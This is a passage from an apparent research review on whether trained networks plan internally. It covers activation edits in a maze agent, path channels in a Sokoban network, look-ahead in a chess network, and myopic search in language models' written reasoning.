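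The contrast is smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities shifted by 1.26% when the copied activations came from a random maze and by 0.88% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made no visible difference.

The agent also treated the copied location like real cheese, going to it if it was near the corner and tending to ignore it if it was far from the corner.

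### Redirecting the agent by editing activations

Mini and colleagues next chose a square in the maze and set the matching activation in channel 55 to a large positive value. Without retraining, this single edit often made the agent go to the chosen area and ignore the cheese.

To measure how well this works, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step on the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If the probability were the same at every step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and 2.6% of the time at 0.695. An agent can recover from a wrong move, so it arrives more often than these figures suggest. In a discussion under the team's blog post, Turner guessed that the edits succeeded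 about 50% of the time for the top left of the largest mazes and about 14% for the bottom right.

The unedited agent already favours squares near the route to the corner, which accounts for part of the 0.647. The edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from that route, but worked less well on squares farther from it. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

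Another intervention used the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to take the branch towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Members of the team suggested that subtraction hides the cheese from the rest of the network, while adding a second signal has no effect on a network that already detects the cheese. In several mazes, but not all, subtraction produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese.

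A reader of the blog post objected that channel 55 might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is rather than a motivation to go there. Turner replied that by "motivation" he means whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that depends on where the cheese is, including the location signal. The objection matters for judging a planner description because an edit that changes only the agent's belief about the cheese leaves its goal unchanged, and adds little to what researchers learn by moving the cheese itself.

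*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies a related agent with a smaller network. The agent was trained on a game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks, it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. The same channels responded to all the targets, at different strengths, and none was specific to one target. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time. The thesis's author warns that an edit like this may work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Being able to redirect an agent therefore does not necessarily mean knowing how it chooses.

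### Three descriptions of the same network

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one prevails. This interpretation draws on shard theory, which Quintin Pope developed with Turner, the study's supervisor, to explain how training shapes motivation. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) quotes a definition of a shard as a "contextually activated decision influence". According to the theory, training strengthens the influences that lead to reward, and each becomes most active in situations like those where it was rewarded. In training, this agent was rewarded for approaching cheese that was close to the corner and usually close to the agent. Its attraction to the cheese should therefore weaken as the cheese gets farther from the corner or from the agent, and the regressions show this pattern.

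Turner had proposed testing for a straight-line effect before the project began, so the effect was a real prediction of the theory, although it turned out to be the least certain of the three. Networks trained with the cheese confined to the top right square, or to a 2 by 2 block, did not pursue cheese outside the corner region at all. In training, going to the corner had been enough, or nearly enough, to earn their reward.

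The second description is a planner with one composite reward function. Grietzer and Turner sketch an agent that receives a reward every turn, which grows as it nears the corner, plus a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. The agent discounts later rewards and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. It gives up little reward by making a detour near the corner, because it keeps collecting high rewards along the way, while a detour farther off delays its arrival at the better squares. The cheese's distance from the corner would therefore affect the agent's choice without any change in its goal. Grietzer and Turner doubt that such a model would predict the agent's choices well, but they didn't test it. The model also requires the agent not to know that the cheese ends the episode, even though every successful training episode ended that way.

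The third is a heuristic policy with a location input. The positions of the cheese and the corner and the layout of the walls each add support for some move, and the agent makes the move with the most support. The student project found channels near the end of the network that fit this description. Strong activation in one of them, channel 73, acts as a signal to go right. When this channel was strongly active at a fork, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, whether or not the cheese was in its training region. The cheese lay that way every time when it was in that region, but in only about a third of mazes when it was elsewhere.

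A similar channel, number 121, signals "up". The project's author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% before. This shows that the channel influences the agent's moves, often harmfully when the cheese is in that corner. The result doesn't rule out planning, because earlier layers still have to compute that the route goes up, and they might do so by searching.

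The heuristic can't be as crude as "go up and right". Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the same agent a maze in which it could step up but had to step left to make progress, and it chose left with 96% probability. When they placed the agent in the corner, it gave the step towards the cheese a probability below 10%, which suggests that the corner isn't a stop on the way to the cheese. Each of these results comes from a single maze.

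The descriptions do make different predictions:

| Test | Composite reward with a planner | Several goals switched by context | Heuristic policy with a location input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps, cheese closer in a straight line | No change if the search reaches the cheese | Goes for the cheese more often | Goes for the cheese more often |
| Route to the cheese first leads away from it | Keeps going once it has set off | May turn back when the cheese is farther off | May turn back or get stuck |
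| Long, winding route of a kind rare in training | Finds the way, within its search limit | Depends on how it finds routes to each goal | Often takes a wrong turn |

The middle row may be the most useful test, because it needs no assumption about what the rewards are worth. For a planner with fixed rewards for the cheese and the corner, each step from the fork towards the cheese brings the cheese one step closer and puts the corner one step farther away. This shifts the comparison in the cheese's favour by a factor of 1/γ², so an agent that has set off towards the cheese should not turn back, apart from slips. If the agent repeatedly turned back where the route bends away from the cheese, that would be strong evidence against any such planner, unless its search was too short to reach past the bend. The composite reward would need a separate calculation because it depends on every square along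 the way. Grietzer and Turner suspect that the agent's priorities do change with its position, but only weakly, and their statistics cover only one choice per maze.

The second and third descriptions differ less sharply. Shard theory allows shards to be simple heuristics, and the channels that push for "up" and "right" would fit either one. "Several goals" predicts more than "several heuristics" only if the agent can find its way to each destination along unfamiliar routes. The agent has reached the corner in new mazes, which is some evidence that it can, but it responds poorly to edits far from the usual route, which suggests that the ability has limits.

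In a discussion of the statistics, Turner argued that search is very awkward to build into a deep convolutional network and that the maze agent's network was unlikely to contain any. That is a reasonable expectation for a network with a fixed number of layers and no memory, but it is not a finding. The Sokoban network that plans is also convolutional, though it has memory.

### The choices that remain unexplained

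Predictions from the three distances are wrong for more than one choice in six. Some of these errors must be due to chance, because the agent draws each action at random from its probabilities and the regressions used one run per maze. If the agent takes the branch to the cheese 70% of the time at some fork, no description can predict its choice there with more than 70% accuracy. Running each maze many times would show how many of the errors are not due to chance.

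Other failures may reflect destinations that nobody listed. In some mazes, the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The blog post reports that the team first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". It could also be that a heuristic policy failed to navigate these mazes, or that a planner reached the limit of its search.

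This evidence has not seriously tested any of the descriptions. Adding another goal or trigger can explain any leftover choice, and adding a search limit can do the same for a planner. The regression shows that the choice is predictable, which is consistent with all the descriptions. A stricter comparison would fit a composite-reward planner and a set of context rules to the same mazes, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and score both on new mazes with bends and dead ends.

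The comparison should also include several networks trained the same way. The behavioural pattern held in most of the 13 networks, but the work on cheese-tracking channels covers only one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied considerably with the random seed, so another network might well represent the cheese differently even if it made the same choices.

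## Checking whether a network plans internally

In the maze network, researchers found activations that track the cheese, but no representation of a route to it. In networks that play Sokoban, they have found representations of routes, altered them, and worked out much of the procedure that produces them. The Sokoban networks were trained with model-free methods, so they are the strongest case for the claim that training can create a planner that nobody built in.

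### Why Sokoban rewards planning

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. The usual training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Before discounting, solving a four-box level in 30 steps gives a return of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An agent that places three boxes, traps the fourth and wanders until a 120-step limit gets 3 − 12 = −9. A rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" will sometimes block a corridor that the other boxes need. In the mazes with cheese, a wrong turn wastes only a few steps, so an agent can do well with much less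 foresight.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network whose convolutional layers have memory and run several times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and three ticks per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the squares of the board.

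### Extra time before the first move

If a network plans, more computing time before it acts should help it find better plans. Researchers can provide this time by adding "thinking steps", in which they show the network the starting position again and ignore the move it outputs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate dropped slightly.

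The extra thinking steps seem to keep the agent from pushing boxes too early. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions.

The agents also take extra time without any prompting. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles, in which the agent paces around and returns to where it was without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1. Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level. Several experiments suggest that the agent uses this time to compute:

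- Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total time they spent on pacing and standing still stayed about the same.

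Extra time could still help a heuristic policy. The layers pass information mainly between neighbouring squares, so a network that only reacts to walls may need several ticks to respond to distant ones.

### Decoding future moves

A more direct check is to look for the plan itself. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a label from a weighted sum of activations, to predict two labels for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode, and if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so, in which direction. The true labels come from what the agent goes on to do.

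Each probe had only 160 parameters and read only the 32 activations at the square it was making a prediction about. A comparison probe that read the board itself did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict its future moves. Reading the activations at the eight neighbouring squares as well barely improved the predictions, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

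Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own versions of these probes on harder levels, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed moves and false alarms. The probe for boxes scored 86.4% and the probe for the agent's steps scored 72.3%. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The decoded plans also improve with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that its decoded plan came closer to matching the moves it eventually made. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box it would push to which target. These revisions suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are individual examples.

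Bush and colleagues also found, across snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, that agents began to benefit reliably from extra thinking steps only once probes could decode their plans well. However, a network could compute a forecast of its own moves without using it, and a probe would decode that forecast just as easily.

### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan by changing it. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

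Some of these levels had two routes for the agent, and others had two routes for a box. The researchers ran 200 levels of each type and repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | With random edit | Box takes long route | With random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

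The edits applied to only a few squares, but in the examples shown, the agent's decoded plan also changed along the rest of the route, as expected if the network builds a connected plan from smaller parts.

Results on handmade levels might overstate how well the method works, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on 24,000 cases from standard difficult levels. Editing the direction of a box's next push worked in 49.3% of cases. Many edits failed because the agent did not carry out pushes that would have trapped a box. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases.

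After the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This looks like replanning, but Taufeeque and colleagues caution that the network may instead have been responding to the unedited squares, which still held information about the old plan.

These edits change the agent's route but not its goal, so although they show that the plan drives its moves, they don't show what it is planning for. Attempts to edit the destination have been much less successful. A probe that predicted which target the next box would go to had an F1 score of 54.3%, and edits made with it changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 4.6% of cases.

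### Reconstructing the algorithm

The most demanding check is to explain how the network builds its plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines all 96 channels of one DRC and identifies 59 "path channels", which hold planned movements. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others hold later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

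Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not explain this difference, because erasing what a random 37 of them had stored still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

The plan develops through kernels, the small pattern detectors in a convolutional layer. The process works roughly as follows:

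1. *Start.* Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate path channels at nearby squares.
2. *Extend.* Other kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn, so a path turns mainly when it can't go on.
3. *Prune.* Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along the path and weaken it, which gives another path a chance.
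4. *Select.* Where paths for a box conflict, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest direction remains.
5. *Act.* The network copies the box's route into the channels for the agent's movements, adds a route from the agent to the box, and reads off the next move.

In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target continued straight ahead at a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative values then travelled back to the junction and weakened the path. The search took the other branch, which met the path coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through that wall.

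They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when the network was about to drop part of a plan. The intervention preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained with different random seeds.

### How this differs from textbook search

The DRC extends many path fragments at once, and the selection step chooses a path for each box locally. Unlike A-star search, the network does not appear to work out the whole board position after each push. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which shortens the agent's walk, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it coordinates the boxes.

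All three layers contain path channels, whose activations behave a little like *Q*-values: targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network follows the stronger path. Unlike *Q*-values, though, the activations don't fall as a path gets longer, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in training. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects sooner.

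Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. An observer who saw only normal play could reasonably infer that the network values short routes, and would wrongly expect it to choose the shorter path in the first case.

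Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, after failing to find a stored value for each plan. In later work, they did find competing plans. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the path channels until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

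On this basis they call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself runs an optimisation process. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the scoring part more cautiously as "sort of a value function". The mechanistic claim is true of the DRC, which represents possible routes, compares them and acts on the result. But it compares activation strengths, not predicted returns, so finding the planner has not produced a reward function that the network maximises.

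### Whether a bounded planner would predict the errors

A planner with a search budget, like the model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, would also push a box too early if the resulting trap lay beyond its search. Other findings fit such a model badly:

- *Thinking time.* The number of thinking steps the DRC needs for a level does not correlate with the number of positions that A-star examines. A planner with an A-star budget should need more time on the levels where A-star has more to examine.
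- *Long corridors.* The DRC solves simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones, however many thinking steps it gets. Its path activations fade with distance. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 extended its success to 25 by 25, while a planner short of time would only need more time.
- *Irrelevant details.* Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. An error of this kind is more typical of a heuristic.
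- *Pacing.* A standard planner model searches without using up moves in the game, so it has no reason to walk in circles. It would need an extra rule for deciding when to pay for more computation.

An observer could revise the model by adding a maximum path length, a penalty for thinking and a bias towards straight lines, but the revised model would need a new test. None of the results here comes from fitting a bounded planner to the agent's moves, though the comparison with A-star is the closest. A fitted model could be tested on whether it predicts which box the agent pushes first in new levels and which harder levels the agent makes unsolvable.

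A network can contain a planner even when the standard planner models predict its errors poorly. An observer who tried only those models might wrongly conclude that the DRC doesn't plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The other well-studied case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Unlike the DRC, it learned by imitating the output of a planner, in this case a search.

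Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not, each with a best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for one square into the run on the original board. The destination square of the third move, the player's second, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged a reduction of only 0.55.

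The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, and they deliberately chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the signal for the seventh was weak. How the network processed future moves varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Cruz also reports that disrupting the squares used by one line often led the network to choose an alternative line, which is some evidence that it compares lines.

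A network can look ahead and still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer had the right solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism worked much the same in these puzzles as in solved ones. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

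Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. Weakening the network's response to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances favoured the correct move over the one it played. It is therefore more accurate to say that a heuristic overrode the look-ahead in these positions than to describe the network as a planner with a reward for safety.

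### What a negative result would show

A network that gains nothing from extra time may still plan. A network without memory can't benefit from seeing the same position again, but Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one that plays Sokoban. Their finding weakens the argument that the maze agent's design makes search unlikely. A network with memory may also learn to finish its planning in the time it normally has. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the benefit of thinking steps on medium-difficulty levels slowly shrank late in training, while its success rate on those levels kept rising.

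If a probe can't find a plan, the network may still have one, stored in a form the probe can't read or in terms the researchers didn't think of. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe, for example, had to combine activations from pairs of squares, whereas the Sokoban probes needed only one square at a time. A failed probe is stronger evidence against planning if the same kind of probe succeeds on a similar network that is known to plan.

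A failed edit shows only that changing those particular activations in that way doesn't redirect the agent. In 2024, editing the agent's planned steps with a probe worked in only 20.7% of cases, even when any of several alternative directions counted as a success. Editing the path channels directly later raised the success rate to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. In that case, the plan did influence behaviour, but the first edit had missed part of it.

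Failing to reconstruct an algorithm is the weakest evidence against planning, since even in the DRC, 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. The best evidence would come from reconstructing the heuristic the network uses and predicting from it where the network will fail on new levels with traps and dead ends.

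## Whether language models choose moves as planners do

The Sokoban and chess networks compute only in their activations. A language model can also work in text, because it reads back everything it has written, and developers often put it inside a program that calls it many times. Planning could therefore happen in several places:

- *One forward pass.* The model runs its input through its layers once and outputs probabilities for the next token. Any look at the future has to fit into that run.
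- *Written reasoning.* Before it answers, the model writes a chain of thought, in which it can name moves, replies and verdicts.
- *Surrounding software.* A program asks the model for several plans, tries them and keeps the best one, or makes the model carry out a plan step by step.

A planner description may fit one of these but not another: what a model writes, how it chooses a move, and the system it is part of. A model might write about moves far ahead but base its choice on the next move, and a model that never compares outcomes can be part of a system that does.

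### Planning within one forward pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped graphs to measure planning without written reasoning. In each graph, several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives the list of connections and the name of a target node at the end of one branch, and has to name that branch's first node. All the branches look alike from the centre, so a model can beat guessing only by following connections, for instance backwards from the target.

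A network with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, handled branches three steps long. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 handled seven with solved examples in its prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model passed a length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

Language models seem to have more trouble discovering the procedure than running it. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single branch length and gave it credit only for the right final answer. Models trained on six steps or more never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could handle up to eight when tested. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks handled at least 15 steps after training on short and long branches together. When Xu and colleagues instead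 trained models to write out the backward trace, the models solved 20-step graphs, the longest attempted, after only 20 training updates.

The errors look like those of a bounded planner. On branches longer than those in its training, a fine-tuned model usually named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. A search that works back from the target and stops too early would make the same mistake. The task is a narrow kind of planning, though, because the model is given the destination and has no outcomes to compare.

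In ordinary text, forward planning means that a model's activations already carry information about words it has yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied this with rhymes, where a model can settle on the last word of a line before it writes the rest. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, cite that work among the evidence for planning and try to explain why such plans often look short. They propose that a person's prompt differs slightly from text the model would produce itself, which leaves the model uncertain about what response the prompt calls for. On this account, its first plan reflects general habits, then shifts towards the instruction and settles as the model's own text accumulates.

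They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to write lists of 60 random guesses of adult heights, one from each of 69 starting values. Regressions on the activations predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones. Late in the lists, though, activations from eight tokens earlier accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's. This fits the proposal, but the lists may have become repetitive because each model always picked its most probable token. Activations that track a repeating list would predict its next entries even if the model had no plan. The researchers also did not edit the activations to see whether the later numbers changed.

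In another experiment, the language models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. It averaged 9.4 when the list was Llama's own earlier output, as the proposal predicts. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of list was not statistically significant at any of the seven means tested. If the proposal is right, a planner model that commits to one plan at the start will describe these language models least accurately in their opening words.

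### Extracting search trees from written reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to fit planner models to a language model's choices. It uses four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 grid and the first to line up four wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good play. Researchers had also already fitted planner models to people's moves in the game.

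Chen and colleagues ran a tournament in which each pair of 27 models played four games, 1,404 in all. Many companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Those 14 models produced 9,696 traces.

GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree. Suppose a model writes that it could play (2,4), to which the opponent might reply (1,3) or (2,2), or that it could play (0,3). The tree has two branches, one for each candidate move, and the branch for (2,4) splits into two replies. The tree's breadth is the number of candidate moves, which is 2 here. Its depth is the length of the longest sequence of moves, counting both players, which is also 2. GPT-5 had instructions to include only moves that the trace explicitly names.

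To check GPT-5's extraction, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the human one exactly in 75% of cases and had the same depth in 98.6%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single move. Errors were somewhat more common at greater depths, but GPT-5 added about as many deep moves as it missed, so the extraction probably didn't make the search look shallower than it was.

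### How depth and breadth relate to winning

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played in the tournament at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it wrote larger trees and won more games. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement, although it may also have helped the model read the board correctly.

The average search depth per model ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, with a mean of 1.78. Earlier research estimated that human players search 4 to 6 moves deep, and that better players search deeper. Researchers can't read a person's search tree, so they inferred the human depths by fitting a planner to people's moves, and this difference in method may explain part of the gap.

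When Chen and colleagues used depth and breadth together to predict win rates, only breadth was a significant predictor. Its coefficient was 0.075 (*p* = 0.0025), compared with −0.015 (*p* = 0.82) for depth. The regression could have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it included so few models and depth and breadth rose together. The evidence that considering more candidates helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that looking further ahead doesn't.

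### Which planner model predicts the moves

To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for turning a tree into a choice. All the rules score a board *s* with the same function *h*(*s*), a weighted sum of features such as pieces near the centre, pairs, and unblocked rows of three. The function counts a player's own features positively and the opponent's negatively, and the weight on threats can depend on whose turn it is. The rules differ in which boards they score:

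- The *full-tree model* scores the boards at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for that player.
- The *myopic model* scores the board straight after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
- The *discount model* mixes the two. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the deeper boards count. At 0 it is the myopic model and at 1 the full-tree model.
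- The *no-tree model* scores the board after every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions that move.

Each rule then gives a candidate with value *V* a probability proportional to exp(*V*), which is the Boltzmann formula with β absorbed into the feature weights. The researchers fitted the weights separately to each language model's moves.

The rules can disagree sharply. Suppose a trace includes moves A and B. The board scores 3 after A, which is better than the 2 after B. But the trace includes one reply to each move, and after those replies the scores drop to −5 for A and 1 for B.

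| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of playing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Full-tree | −5 | 1 | 0.2% |

The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two was correct, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every language model. In the earlier research, tree search predicted human players' moves better than a myopic rule did.

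The no-tree model did worse than the myopic one, so the traces do contain information about the choice, namely which moves are in contention. That information helped most for language models that considered only a few candidates, which suggests that these models mostly choose a move when they propose candidates, before they compare any.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their fitting method could tell the rules apart. They simulated players that followed each rule, fitted both rules to the simulated moves, and recovered the correct rule for 12 of the 13 language models, all but the one with the least data. They also replaced the features with a more general set, in case features designed for human play had biased the comparison toward the myopic rule. The myopic model still fitted better than the full-tree model in every case, and γ fell to zero for ten of the 13 language models. It was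 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. For these three, deeper moves appear to affect the choice, but less than the next move does.

The full-tree model may also have had an unfair disadvantage. In the 140 hand-transcribed traces, the annotator counted 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no reply attached. The full-tree model therefore often compares a board before the opponent's turn with a board after it, which has an extra opposing piece. If a language model explores replies to the moves it already favours, the full-tree model will undervalue the moves that the language model goes on to play. The turn-dependent weight on threats may correct this only partly.

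The myopic rule also takes the opponent's threats into account. It scores a board lower if the opponent has three pieces in a row with a free square at the end, because the opponent could complete the row next turn. Language models that gave the opponent's threats more weight relative to their own won more games. Any planner that searches only one step, including the myopic rule, is also a heuristic policy, so the rule's fit can't show which description is right.

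### Removing the deeper reasoning

Chen and colleagues ran a direct test that doesn't depend on any scoring function. They deleted parts of three models' written reasoning, had each model answer again from what was left, and counted how often its move changed. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labelled each paragraph of the reasoning by its branch and the depth of its moves. The percentages below are for the three models in order.

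| Text deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, but keeping paragraphs only about candidate moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, but also keeping paragraphs only about replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves, so the models weren't just copying their last line. Deleting the whole branch had a large effect, and restoring the paragraphs about the candidate move removed nearly all of that effect. Restoring the discussion of replies as well made little further difference.

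This shows that the final answer hardly draws on the deeper text directly, but the deeper text could still affect it indirectly. A model might work through several replies and then write that the candidate is safe. That verdict names only the candidate, so it would probably count as a paragraph about the candidate and not be deleted. To rule this out, researchers would have to alter the deeper analysis and have the model regenerate the reasoning that follows. The fitted models make a large indirect effect less likely, since verdicts based on deep search should have made the full-tree model a better predictor.

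Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write lookahead without using it. It may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. It may also be right to discount its own forecasts. A model with a 90% chance of updating the board correctly at each move will have the right board after four moves only 66% of the time. A bounded planner with unreliable forecasts should give distant boards less weight, so short-sighted choices aren't necessarily evidence against a planner description.

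### Why other tests find more planning, or less

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports a much closer match between reasoning and action. It uses level-*k* models, which describe players by how many rounds of reasoning they do about what the other player will do. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

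In one of their four games, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 asks for 68, which earns 92 against level 0, and level 2 asks for 66. Every level up to 10 has its own amount, so an observer can infer a player's level from the amount requested. Many standard games lack this property. In a simple bargaining game, for example, levels 0 and 2 can make the same offer.

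Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the depth of the written reasoning matched the depth of the action almost perfectly. Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the exact correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54%, but was within one level of the correct action in at least 91%. Above level 4, its reasoning and action both tended to stop one round early. Its individual best responses were correct, so a planner with a slightly short search describes its errors well.

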